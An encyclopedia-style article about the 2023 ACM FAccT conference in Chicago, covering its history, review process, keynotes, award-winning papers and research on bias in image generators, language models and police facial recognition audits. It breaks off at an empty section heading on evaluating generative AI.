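# ACM FAccT 2023 in Chicago and its response to large language models

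## The conference, its organizers and its 2023 programme

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a yearly academic meeting about how computer systems affect people, for example when they help decide who gets a loan, whom the police stop or which patients get extra care. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists, sponsors it. The sixth edition was held in Chicago from 12 to 15 June 2023. It was the first since OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Such a model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Language models are one kind of generative model, the class of models that produce text, images or other content. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion are another.

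FAccT researchers call their subject "sociotechnical" because they study technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it. A study of a hiring algorithm, for example, also covers the employer who bought it and the law the employer must obey. Attendees therefore come from many fields. Northwestern Engineering's *Examining Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Socio-Technical Systems* lists computer scientists, educators, journalists, lawyers, philosophers and policy experts. Commentators in 2023 usually placed FAccT under "AI ethics", a loose label for research on harms already happening. They contrasted this with "AI safety", an equally loose label for work on severe risks from more capable systems, including existential risk, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

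FAccT grew out of a workshop on fairness in machine learning that the computer scientists Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt started in 2014. It became a conference in New York in February 2018 and was called FAT* until 2020; dblp's bibliography page, *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)*, lists both names. The 2021 edition was online and the 2022 edition was in Seoul. According to Northwestern Engineering's *AI Ethics Debate at Chicago Conference, Precursor to CASMI's Next Workshop* (2023), 828 people from 35 countries attended the Chicago conference.

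### Language models at FAccT before ChatGPT

The conference had discussed large language models before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* there, criticising the race to build ever larger models. They argued that training them takes a great deal of energy and money, and that the people harmed by the environmental effects are often not those who benefit. They also argued that text scraped from the internet over-represents dominant views, and that developers were gathering more of it than they could document. The title refers to their argument that a language model strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning themselves and may assume fluent text was written by someone who understands it. The paper recommended putting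 more effort into choosing and documenting data before building larger models. Gebru had left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

A year later a large team, most of it from the AI company DeepMind, offered something closer to a catalogue. *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models*, which appears in the *Proceedings of 2022 5th ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* (2022), sorts 21 risks into six areas:

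- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from conversing with a system that seems human
- environmental and economic harms

"Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" separated risks that researchers had already observed from those they only anticipated. The field had terms for the harms of language models by mid-2022, but some of those harms were forecasts, because few members of the public had yet conversed with such a model. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a co-author of the paper, went on to help run the 2023 programme.

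### What the calendar allowed

ACM FAccT set the deadlines for 2023 papers as follows.

| Date | Event | Days since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| 30 January 2023 | Abstracts due | 61 |
| 6 February 2023 | Full papers due | 68 |
| 6 April 2023 | Authors learn the decisions | 127 |
| 12–15 June 2023 | Conference | 194–197 |

An author who started a paper on ChatGPT the day it came out therefore had 68 days to finish, and had to settle the list of co-authors a week before the deadline. That is enough time for a legal or conceptual argument, but very little for a study that has to recruit participants, get ethics approval and analyse the results. OpenAI released its next large model, GPT-4, on 14 March, when reviewers already had the papers.

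Only one paper title in the 2023 programme contains the word ChatGPT, and that paper, *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, is a legal analysis. Researchers had had more time to study image generators, because Stable Diffusion had been public since August 2022. Federico Bianchi and colleagues, for example, had already posted their study of stereotypes in generated images as a preprint in November 2022.

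Besides papers, FAccT includes tutorials and a track called CRAFT, whose panels and workshops bring in activists, artists, workers, journalists and policy staff alongside academics. ACM FAccT describes one 2023 panel, on how researchers can take part in policy debates, that included former advisers to the White House and the Federal Trade Commission. Tutorials and CRAFT sessions do not need a finished study behind them, and they focused more on the new systems than the papers did. In ACM FAccT's schedule, ten of the 153 papers (about 7%) have titles that name language models, language-vision models, text-to-image models or generative AI. The same is true of three of the 14 tutorials and four of the 22 CRAFT sessions that the organizers had not cancelled, together about one in five.

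These numbers are small, and counting titles misses papers that discuss language models at length without naming them in the title. CRAFT would probably lean towards current disputes in any year. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect from the deadlines. Keynote speakers had even more freedom because they could discuss that week's events, and the public statement on AI harms that came out of the conference did not have to wait for a review cycle.

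### Organizers and review

ACM FAccT lists Christina Harrington, Sarah Fox, Aziz Huq and Chenhao Tan as the general co-chairs. Harrington and Fox worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and Huq and Tan at the University of Chicago. In a media advisory a week before the opening, ACM (2023) quoted Fox as saying that the conference was taking place "at a moment of growing public discussion" about the social challenges of AI.

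A separate group of four program co-chairs oversaw paper review and set the agenda. They were Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University; Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University; Kasirzadeh, a philosopher then at the University of Edinburgh; and Berk Ustun, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego. This mix of disciplines fairly reflects what the conference wants to be. The reviewing body was more technical. Of the 97 area chairs ACM FAccT lists, 47 handled algorithm development or the evaluation of data and algorithms, compared with 11 for law and policy and seven for philosophy. The wider programme committee included staff of companies building generative models, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, though members did not represent their employers.

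The call for papers divided the field into ten areas, from algorithm development to historical and cultural critique. Large models got one explicit mention, under law: "regulating large/foundation models". (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses.) Review then went like this:

1. Authors registered a title, an abstract and one or more areas, and a week later submitted a paper of up to 14 pages without their names on it.
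2. The area chairs recruited reviewers from the relevant disciplines. Several people read each paper, and neither side knew who the other was.
3. Reviewers judged relevance, quality and potential impact by the standards of the paper's own area, so that a legal paper did not have to look like a computer science paper.
4. The program chairs weighed ethical soundness alongside technical soundness where they had concerns. Approval from a university ethics board did not settle the matter by itself.

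Authors also chose between two forms of publication. Archival papers appear in full in the proceedings. Non-archival papers are presented at the conference but published only as abstracts, so their authors can still submit the full text to a journal. This option exists mainly for fields such as law and philosophy, where journals matter more than conferences. Reviewers did not know which form an author had chosen. Authors could not yet respond to reviews in a formal rebuttal. FAccT introduced rebuttals in 2024, with a 48-hour window, and extended the window to six days in 2025, as the program chairs explain in ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025).

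FAccT 2023 accepted 150 of 608 submissions, or just under 25%, according to Michigan Tech's *A Paper by Ph.D. Student Zichong Wang Accepted by FAccT Conference*. The schedule lists 153 papers, which makes that figure credible but doesn't confirm it exactly. Submissions rose to 725 in 2024 and 812 in 2025, a third more than in 2023, while the acceptance rate changed much less, to 24.1% and then 26.8%. These totals don't show how much of the growth after ChatGPT came from work on generative models.

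The organizers' call for papers especially welcomed work from outside North America and Europe, because most of the conference's scholarship had come from those two regions. *WEIRD FAccTs*, one of the accepted papers, examined 128 earlier FAccT papers with human participants and found that 84% had drawn those participants only from Western countries.

### Four days in Chicago

After two years of online and hybrid meetings, the general chairs wanted people to attend in person. In their letter to attendees (ACM FAccT, 2023), they asked every paper's authors to send someone to Chicago and gave each speaker eight to ten minutes. Each hour-long session had five papers, which left perhaps 10 to 20 minutes to discuss all of them. Remote attendees could watch the keynotes and tutorials live, but most CRAFT sessions were not broadcast online. On Tuesday evening, students performed *Recursion*, a science-fiction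 play by Hullman and the statistician Andrew Gelman.

There were seven keynotes, which ACM FAccT lists with their speakers:

- Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House science office, opened the conference on 12 June.
- Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor and researcher at Berkeley, spoke on algorithms in health care.
- Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute led a panel with three organizers of data workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform.
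- Moritz Hardt, co-founder of the original workshop and by then a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, spoke on the power of predictions.
- Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, asked what online work platforms would look like if designers started from the needs of workers instead of data.
- Charlotte Burrows, chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, discussed civil rights and AI in employment. Her agency had been examining algorithmic hiring tools since 2021.
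- Trina Reynolds-Tyler and Tarak Shah closed the series with a project on complaints against the Chicago police. Volunteers had labelled over 4,000 records, which the team used to train a model that finds allegations of gender-based violence in the files.

Of the published abstracts, only the one for Hanna's panel mentions generative AI. Obermeyer's and Hardt's subjects are examples of the field's other work.

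Obermeyer spoke about audits. In this field, an audit is a structured test of a system, or of the organization using it, against a stated standard, and outsiders often carry it out. His best-known audit, published with colleagues in 2019, examined software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted how much a patient would cost and treated that as a measure of how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, and many missed out on extra care. Even an accurate prediction of cost could lead to unfair decisions, because the designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. In Chicago, Obermeyer argued that concrete cases like these can inform abstract notions of fairness.

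Hardt's talk was more mathematical. Most of machine learning assumes that a prediction leaves its target alone. In "performative prediction", a framework that Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2020, the prediction changes the people it is about. Write R(φ, θ) for the average error of model θ on the population as it behaves while model φ is in use. If a platform replaces φ with θ, people respond to the new model, and its error becomes

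R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

The first term measures how well θ fits people as they are now. The bracket measures how the error changes because people have changed their behaviour in response to θ. A platform can lower its total error by learning people's habits better, which reduces the first term, or by steering people towards what it predicts, which reduces the second. A video site that puts a predicted favourite at the top of the screen does some of both. Hardt used this to define a platform's power, roughly as how far it can shift its users' behaviour through its choice of algorithm, and ended with ways users might act together to resist.

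### The best papers

The conference gave six Best Paper Awards, according to Michigan Tech's *MTU ICC Paper wins Best Paper Award at FAccT 2023* (2023). Announcements from the authors' institutions identify four of the winners.

*Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams*, by Zichong Wang and colleagues, deals with models that keep learning as new data arrive. Most methods for making a model fair assume a fixed dataset, so a correction can stop working when the population changes. Wang's team built fairness constraints into the updating process so the correction adapts along with the predictions.

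*The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* came from a group at Stanford, and Stanford RegLab names Arushi Gupta, Victor Wu and Helen Webley-Brown as winners. A 2021 presidential order required US federal agencies to assess whether their programmes treated racial groups equally. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* found that, with rare exceptions, agencies lacked the data on race needed for such an assessment. Privacy and paperwork laws meant to protect people from the state had for decades limited what agencies could collect and share, which made unfair treatment hard to detect.

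The award that NUS Computing announced for Reza Shokri's laboratory was for *On the Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. Developers who train the same model twice often get different fairness scores, even when overall accuracy hardly changes. This makes auditing harder, since a good score from one training run may be partly luck. The paper traced most of the variation to the random order of the training examples. The effect was largest for smaller groups. The paper also found that a deliberately chosen order could improve fairness within a single pass through the data.

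In the fourth winner, *Queer In AI: A Case Study in Community-Led Participatory AI*, the organizers of a volunteer network examine their own work. They argue that a community can shape AI through its own institutions, not only when a research project invites its members to participate, and they criticize forms of participation that exploit the people consulted. CU Boulder covered the award in *Queer in AI wins best paper*.

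None of these four papers is about generative models, so at most two of the six winners were. That is weak evidence about the field's priorities, given when the papers were due. By contrast, the 2025 winners, whose authors had had more than two years with ChatGPT, include a paper by Emma Harvey and colleagues on a method for auditing whether chatbots work equally well for speakers of different dialects (ACM FAccT, *Announcing Best Paper Awards*, 2025).

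## Research and testimony on harms from generative models

ACM FAccT's 2023 schedule lists ten papers whose titles refer to language, language-vision or generative models. Two are about law and release policy. The other eight report tests of models, four on language models, three on image generators, and one on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One of the four language-model papers is about masked language models, an older type that fills in missing words and that few people would call generative. The count excludes *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* because its title doesn't mention a type of model.

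Only one of the eight studies tested ChatGPT itself. Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023), in *I'm fully who I am*, mainly studied three older models and added ChatGPT as a short case study. They used OpenAI's programming interface, which opened on 1 March 2023, about three weeks after the deadline for full papers, so they probably ran that test after submitting. Other studies used models such as Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E and Google's dialogue model LaMDA.

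### Stereotypes in generated images

When a user asks an image generator for a picture of a software developer, the model has to supply a skin colour and gender that the prompt leaves open. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied how Stable Diffusion fills in such details. They generated 100 images from each of their prompts, which covered ten descriptions of people and ten occupations. "A poor person" and "a thug" produced faces with dark skin, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with beards.

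"Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale" compared generated images of people in different occupations with US labour statistics. To classify the images by race and gender, the researchers used CLIP, which turns each image into a vector, or list of numbers. They averaged the vectors for photographs of people in each self-reported race and gender group, then assigned every generated image to the group with the closest average. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of real ones in the United States, and all the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were female.

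Besides exaggerating real majorities, the model reversed a real difference between cooks and chefs. A larger share of American cooks than of American chefs is white, but most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues concluded that the images also reflect ideas about prestige.

Rewording the prompt often didn't help. The prompt "a white poor person" still mostly produced people with darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes. Adding "wealthy" to a prompt for an African man and his house put the man in a suit but didn't change the house. OpenAI had built safeguards against stereotypes into DALL·E, and its pictures of occupations did show people with a range of skin tones. But when the researchers asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, DALL·E showed her listening to someone else. When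 they replaced "disabled" with "blonde", it showed the woman leading the meeting.

The researchers deliberately picked striking examples, which show that such images occur but not how often. The occupation figures are more reliable, though they depend on CLIP, which is a component of Stable Diffusion and may misclassify faces. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compares Stable Diffusion's output with its training images instead of with the workforce. Captions in the training data often state a person's gender, while prompts for an occupation usually don't. Much of the apparent amplification disappeared once the comparison accounted for this difference. This suggests that the model largely copies a skew already present in training images whose captions don't mention gender.

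The percentages describe image generators from 2022 and can't be assumed to hold for current ones. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a related problem in newer models that interpret images. The size of such effects is hard to measure because, according to *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), features of a picture unrelated to gender can distort the scores.

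### What South Asian viewers noticed

In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) asked 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh about cultural details in generated images, such as whether a sari looks Bangladeshi or Indian. CLIP can sort faces into broad racial groups, but that method would not reveal such details. Each participant attended two 90-minute focus groups. Between the sessions, the researchers turned participants' suggestions into 120 prompts and ran each one on two of four models: DALL·E, Stable Diffusion, and Google's Imagen and Parti. Participants then reviewed four images for each of four or five prompts.

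Sometimes the models failed to depict the subject at all. They produced recognizable imitations of Monet and Picasso, but not of well-known South Asian painters such as Sadequain. A prompt for *Heer Ranjha*, a Punjabi love story about two people, returned a single man dressed like a north Indian king.

In other cases the images defaulted to a dominant culture. The prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, but participants also described a hierarchy within the region, with Indian culture used to represent neighbouring countries. Images for "Bangladeshi Language Day" contained Hindi text, although the day commemorates people who died in 1952 demanding recognition for Bengali.

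Participants also recognized stereotypes from film and news. A prompt about people spending their day in Peshawar produced "a dusty street with a few rickshaws" for one Pakistani participant, who had hoped for the city's markets and old woodwork. A Dalit academic (Dalits are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy) objected that pictures of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but none of the community's songs or dances.

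All participants spoke English and 17 of the 36 were academic researchers, so they don't represent South Asia. Also, 16 to 20 images per person can't show how often a model goes wrong. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their study is better read as a list of things to test for, many of which an engineer in California would not think of.

### Pronouns and gender in generated text

Ovalle and colleagues tested whether language models misgender people by referring to them with the wrong pronoun. They used sentences from the Nonbinary Wiki, a community website, to create 2,880 prompts that introduce a person together with a pronoun, such as "Casey is an American actor and they are known for...". The prompts covered *she*, *he*, *they* and three neopronouns, *xe*, *ey* and *fae*, which some non-binary people use. The model continued the text, and a program checked whether the first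 pronoun in the continuation matched the one in the prompt. Human raters checked 1,200 of the continuations from the older models.

| Model | *he*, *she* | *they* | *xe*, *ey*, *fae* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| OPT | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The table gives the share of continuations with the right pronoun. The first three rows use human ratings, while ChatGPT had a separate test with reworded prompts, so the comparison is approximate. OPT's score for neopronouns is also inflated, because the model often just repeated the prompt. Still, ChatGPT did much better than the older models. They often treated *fae* as a noun, putting "a" or "the" before it in 43% of its uses as a subject. ChatGPT almost never made that kind of mistake, but it still used the wrong pronoun for about a quarter of the people with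 neopronouns.

A second experiment, on the three older models only, used prompts that state a person's gender. The researchers scored the continuations with Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a text is. It flagged 6% of the texts about transgender and non-binary people and 2% of those about men and women. Rates varied widely within both groups. The tool flagged 16% of texts for "genderfluid" but 3% for "nonbinary", slightly lower than the 4% for "woman". The rate for "man" was 0.5%. Transgender members of the research team read 20 of the flagged texts about transgender people and agreed that 19 were toxic. This suggests that false alarms were rare among those texts, but it doesn't show how much toxic text the tool missed.

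More recent work suggests caution in interpreting improvements like ChatGPT's. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) tested 30 language models on more than a million prompts about social bias and found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, mainly teaches models to abstain from answering. A model can similarly avoid pronoun errors by repeating a person's name, which would not show that it can use *xe* correctly.

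### Disabled people's judgements of a chatbot

Tools like Perspective screen for rude or hateful text. Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *I wouldn't say offensive but*, found that these tools miss much of what bothers disabled people. They held 19 online focus groups with 56 people who had at least one disability. The groups talked to LaMDA, starting from six prompts such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities completing a task." The researchers had tried to word the prompts to elicit stories about disability without soliciting offensive ones.

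In one of the chatbot's stories, a man in a wheelchair can't cross the street because there is no ramp, until a little girl carries him. In another, a man with no legs becomes a successful comedian and buys two new legs. Participants rarely called such stories offensive, but they objected that disabled characters were passive, sad or in need of fixing, and that the chatbot kept returning to wheelchairs and missing limbs. When one group asked about invisible disabilities, it produced a story about a girl with no arms or legs. Some of the stories were what disabled people call "inspiration porn", which holds up a disabled person's life as motivation for everyone else. One story was based on the assumption that a wheelchair user can't play basketball.

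In a follow-up survey, participants found labels such as "toxic" necessary but too extreme for most of what they had seen. They proposed 33 alternatives, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy". Gadiraju and colleagues used these to develop six questions that people who label training data could ask, such as how far a statement violates someone's autonomy. The study did not measure how often LaMDA produced each type of story.

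Later models do better on some measures. In *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Kamaraj and colleagues reported a marked improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But they scored the sentiment of the text and the regard it showed for people, and a cheerful story about a superhuman disabled worker could do well on both. Models did less well when asked to recognize ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), which appeared at FAccT 2025, found that language models identified some of it but explained it without nuance and in a judgemental tone.

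The problem is worse across cultures. *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) compared Western and Indian language models with disabled people's judgements. The Western models overestimated the harm in ableist comments, the Indian models underestimated it, and both rated comments as less harmful when they were in Hindi. This suggests that text models have cultural gaps similar to those the South Asian participants saw in images.

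### The embedding association test

All of this research judged what models produce, while the embedding association test examines the vectors inside a model, called embeddings. It adapts a psychological test of implicit bias in people. In *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics* (2023), Caliskan credits work from 2016 with finding that language models pick up such biases, and gives an example of one reaching users. ChatGPT translated two sentences from Turkish, which has a gender-neutral pronoun, as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

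In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models*, presented at FAccT 2023, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested nine CLIP models for objectification, psychologists' term for treating a person as a body and disregarding their feelings. The researchers asked whether the models associate emotions more weakly with photographs of partially clothed women than with those of fully clothed women.

CLIP's training brings the vector of an image close to the vector of its caption. Cosine similarity, written cos, measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The test then works like this:

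1. Choose two sets of images, X (fully clothed) and Y (partially clothed), and two sets of texts, A (about an emotion, such as anger) and B (for comparison).
2. For each image w, calculate how much closer it is to the texts in A than to those in B: s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b), where a runs over A and b over B.
3. Calculate the effect size d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all the images.
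4. Shuffle the images between X and Y many times and count how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one.

Here is an example with invented numbers, two images in each set and one text each for A and B.

| Image | cos with "angry" | cos with "neutral" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Clothed 2 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Partially clothed 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
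| Partially clothed 2 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The means of s are 0.05 and 0.02, so the difference is 0.03. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.021, which gives d ≈ 1.44. By convention, 0.8 is already large. But there are only six ways to split four images into two pairs, and one of them is the real split. A difference this large would come up by chance one time in six, which is too often to support any conclusion. d can also be large when the raw similarities hardly differ, because the formula divides by their spread.

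With real photographs, Wolfe and colleagues found that CLIP associated anger and sadness more with the fully clothed women. Both effects were statistically significant, with effect sizes above 0.80 for anger and above 0.50 for sadness.

CLIP matters beyond its own uses because other systems build on it. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that versions of Stable Diffusion that use CLIP to read prompts also learn biases in judging people by their faces. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), a large comparison of CLIP models, links the strength of their biases to the choice of training data.

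The test finds only associations that someone thought to look for. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu try to get around this limit by extracting associations from text that models write freely.

### Does a biased association make a model unfair?

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that a large d on the embedding test doesn't imply that a model will treat people unequally. They distinguish association bias, which the test measures, from empirical fairness, meaning whether a model performs equally well for different groups.

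Suppose a model associates nursing with women, and a shop uses it to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. Few of the reviews mention nurses, so the association rarely affects the results, and the model may be equally accurate for men and women. Another model might have neutral associations and still misclassify reviews written in a dialect that was rare in its training data.

Cabello and colleagues make the case with a thought experiment and data. They compared bias scores and fairness scores across widely used language models and found no correlation. They also found support in sociology and psychology for expecting none. These findings are a good reason not to substitute one type of score for the other. They are weaker evidence that the two are never connected, because different bias tests often give conflicting results and noisy measures can hide a real relationship. The argument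 also has less force for image generators. A classifier's associations may never affect its answers, but a generator has to draw something, and its images often show the association.

The 2025 comparison of CLIP-type models found that association bias correlates with performance, but it measured how well a model does its tasks overall, not whether it does them equally well for everyone. A model could be both more accurate and more biased without any gap in accuracy between groups, so the correlation is not a rebuttal. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2026) is closer to the original question. It found that demographic bias in language models arises from mechanisms specific to each task, which makes it less surprising that one general bias score predicts little about a particular use.

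### Data workers and artists

Some of the people affected by generative models spoke on Alex Hanna's keynote panel in Chicago. They were Brook Hansen, Krista Pawloski and Krystal Kauffman of Turkopticon, a worker-led non-profit for people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. According to the panel's abstract, published by ACM FAccT, tools like ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion rely on a "reserve army" of workers who separate fact from fiction and filter out gory images. The abstract argues that research on AI ethics should put the politics of this labour at its centre. Pawloski's biography also credits such work with letting her support her children, one of whom has special needs.

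The panel's announced subjects included Turkopticon's campaign against mass rejections. When a client on Mechanical Turk rejects finished work, the worker gets no pay and her approval rating falls. Many clients only accept workers with high ratings, so a batch of rejections can also reduce the jobs open to her later. FAccT research depends on this system too. The misgendering study used only raters with an acceptance rate above 95% and based their pay on $12 an hour. Focus group participants received $450 in the disability study and about $300 in the South Asian study, for about three hours each. The focus groups paid for rarer knowledge, and the disability study also allowed for possible distress, but the gap is large even so.

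The CRAFT session "'AI Art' and Its Impact on Artists" ran later the same day, at the same time as a workshop on assessing the social impact of generative AI. Four of its nine listed participants were working artists: Eva Toorenent, Oscar Araya, Reid Southen and Jessica Cheng. The others included Timnit Gebru and the Yale legal scholar Mehtab Khan. According to the abstract on ACM FAccT's site, companies had profited from artists' work without consent or compensation. The abstract also criticizes "data laundering", in which a company profits from a dataset presented as serving academic research, misleading the public and getting around some regulation.

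The abstract also blames the conference's own community, which "has not prevented these very tangible harms", and lists this failure among the topics for discussion. The 2023 papers partly support this complaint. The three that tested image generators examined what the pictures show or how well the models handle concepts in different languages. None focused on whether artists had agreed to have their work used for training.

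## Audits, model release and regulation

The studies of image generators and chatbots recorded what models produce. An audit also compares the results with a standard. Audits had their own paper session on the first afternoon in Chicago. ACM FAccT's schedule also includes a tutorial that day on using undocumented interfaces, the hidden channels through which websites fetch data, for audits. An audit usually has four steps:

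1. The auditors choose a standard, such as a law, a company's own policy or a set of ethical guidelines.
2. They obtain access, for example through a public website, official documents or the owner's cooperation.
3. They carry out the tests.
4. They publish the results. Outside auditors can rarely order anyone to change anything, so they rely on regulators, courts, journalists and customers to act.

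### Police cameras and search suggestions

Facial recognition software compares a face in a picture with a watchlist of known faces. One CRAFT session discussed Randal Reid, a Black man who spent almost a week in jail because of a false match. Testing the software's accuracy would not explain why the police acted on that match.

Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, therefore assessed police forces as well as their software. They compiled legal and ethical standards for England and Wales and got feedback from more than 30 people or groups, including academics, officials, campaigners and police organizations. Radiya-Dixit presented the resulting scorecard at a launch event, transcribed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022). Its questions cover four areas:

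- compliance with human rights, equality and data protection law
- the reliability of the software, including its accuracy for different groups
- how officers review and act on a match, and what happens when someone suffers harm
- expertise and oversight, including from an independent ethics committee and affected communities

The researchers applied the scorecard to three deployments: live cameras used by South Wales Police from 2017 to 2019, live cameras used by London's Metropolitan Police from 2016 to 2019, and a phone app that South Wales officers tried from December 2021 to March 2022. All three failed. South Wales Police had used live recognition at a peaceful protest, and its watchlist included people who had been arrested but not convicted. The Metropolitan Police had tested its software for racial and gender bias but not published the results.

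The police failed the audit for lack of published evidence. This shows that they could not demonstrate good governance, but the audit didn't measure how often the software misidentified Black people, and it can't settle whether any deployment would be acceptable. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022) nevertheless backed a ban on police use in public spaces, partly because the centre considered existing law too weak. At the launch, the UK's surveillance camera commissioner, Fraser Sampson, welcomed the audit but said critics still confronted police with statistics four or five years old. He wanted ethics committees to have the power to halt a deployment.

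South Wales Police did much better in a later audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO (2025) examined how it and neighbouring Gwent Police used facial recognition, and Peters reported a strong result in *Watchdog gives high marks to South Wales Police over facial recognition use*. The force may well have improved, but the regulator mainly checked whether the police used personal information lawfully and had proper safeguards. Radiya-Dixit and Neff also asked, for example, whether the police had consulted affected communities, so the same deployment could pass one audit and fail the other.

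The search-engine audit needed much less access. In *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2023) entered unfinished questions such as "Why are old women so" into Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo! and recorded the suggested endings. They covered about 150 social groups, arranged in eight categories to match the protected groups in Google's moderation policy, so part of the audit's standard came from Google's own commitments.

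Google and DuckDuckGo moderated heavily, especially for sexual orientation, religion, politics and ethnicity. Yahoo! was more permissive, and all three moderated less for age and gender. The researchers' later slides, *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2023), give examples from the stricter engines: "sensitive" and "controlling" for women, and "shallow" and "self-absorbed" for men.

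An outsider sees only the suggestions, though, and has to guess why one is missing. Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, reused the question in November 2023. Google suggested no endings for any of their seven sexual-orientation groups. Of the suggestions it did offer, 53% changed the question or the group. Liu and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to moderation and how much reflected what people search for.

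### Why language models are harder to audit

Both audits examined systems with a fairly clear purpose. Police use facial recognition to find people, and a search engine suggests searches. A language model might write a cover letter or summarize a medical file, and a standard suited to one task may be useless for the other. Organizers of an online ACM FAccT workshop on text-to-image models saw a similar problem, with developers and auditors struggling to anticipate how people will use an adaptable model.

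Outsiders also have less access when a company offers a model only through its own website, because they can't inspect the training data or separate the model's behaviour from that of the filters around it. A CRAFT panel on "digital trade" warned that these limits could become harder to change, because technology companies wanted trade agreements to guarantee secrecy for algorithms and source code. According to the panel's abstract, such guarantees could outlaw proactive monitoring. In October 2023 the US government withdrew its support for rules of this kind at the World Trade Organization.

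Auditors must also decide exactly what to test. In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2024) asked seven chat models about 171 social groups. They varied the template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, and the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. Ordinary users never see either. A classifier flagged one response from Meta's Llama-2 as toxic when the model had its usual template and no system prompt, and 136 when the template was removed. Adding a safety instruction raised Falcon's count from 162 to 222.

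The measured refusal rate also depended on how refusals were detected. When Llama-2 had the safety instruction, a rule that looks for phrases like "I'm sorry" counted 99% of its responses as refusals, while a method that uses a language model to classify responses counted 51%. The researchers' preliminary slides from November 2023 had described moderation as absent in Llama-2, but in the 2024 paper it refused more than any other model. A difference in version or prompt format is a likely explanation, since refusals also fell sharply in the 2024 tests when the template was missing.

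All seven models were downloaded, so another team could repeat the tests on the same files. A company can replace a hosted model with a new version, so an auditor who gets a different result a month later may not know whether the model or the test has changed.

### A framework for evaluating generative AI

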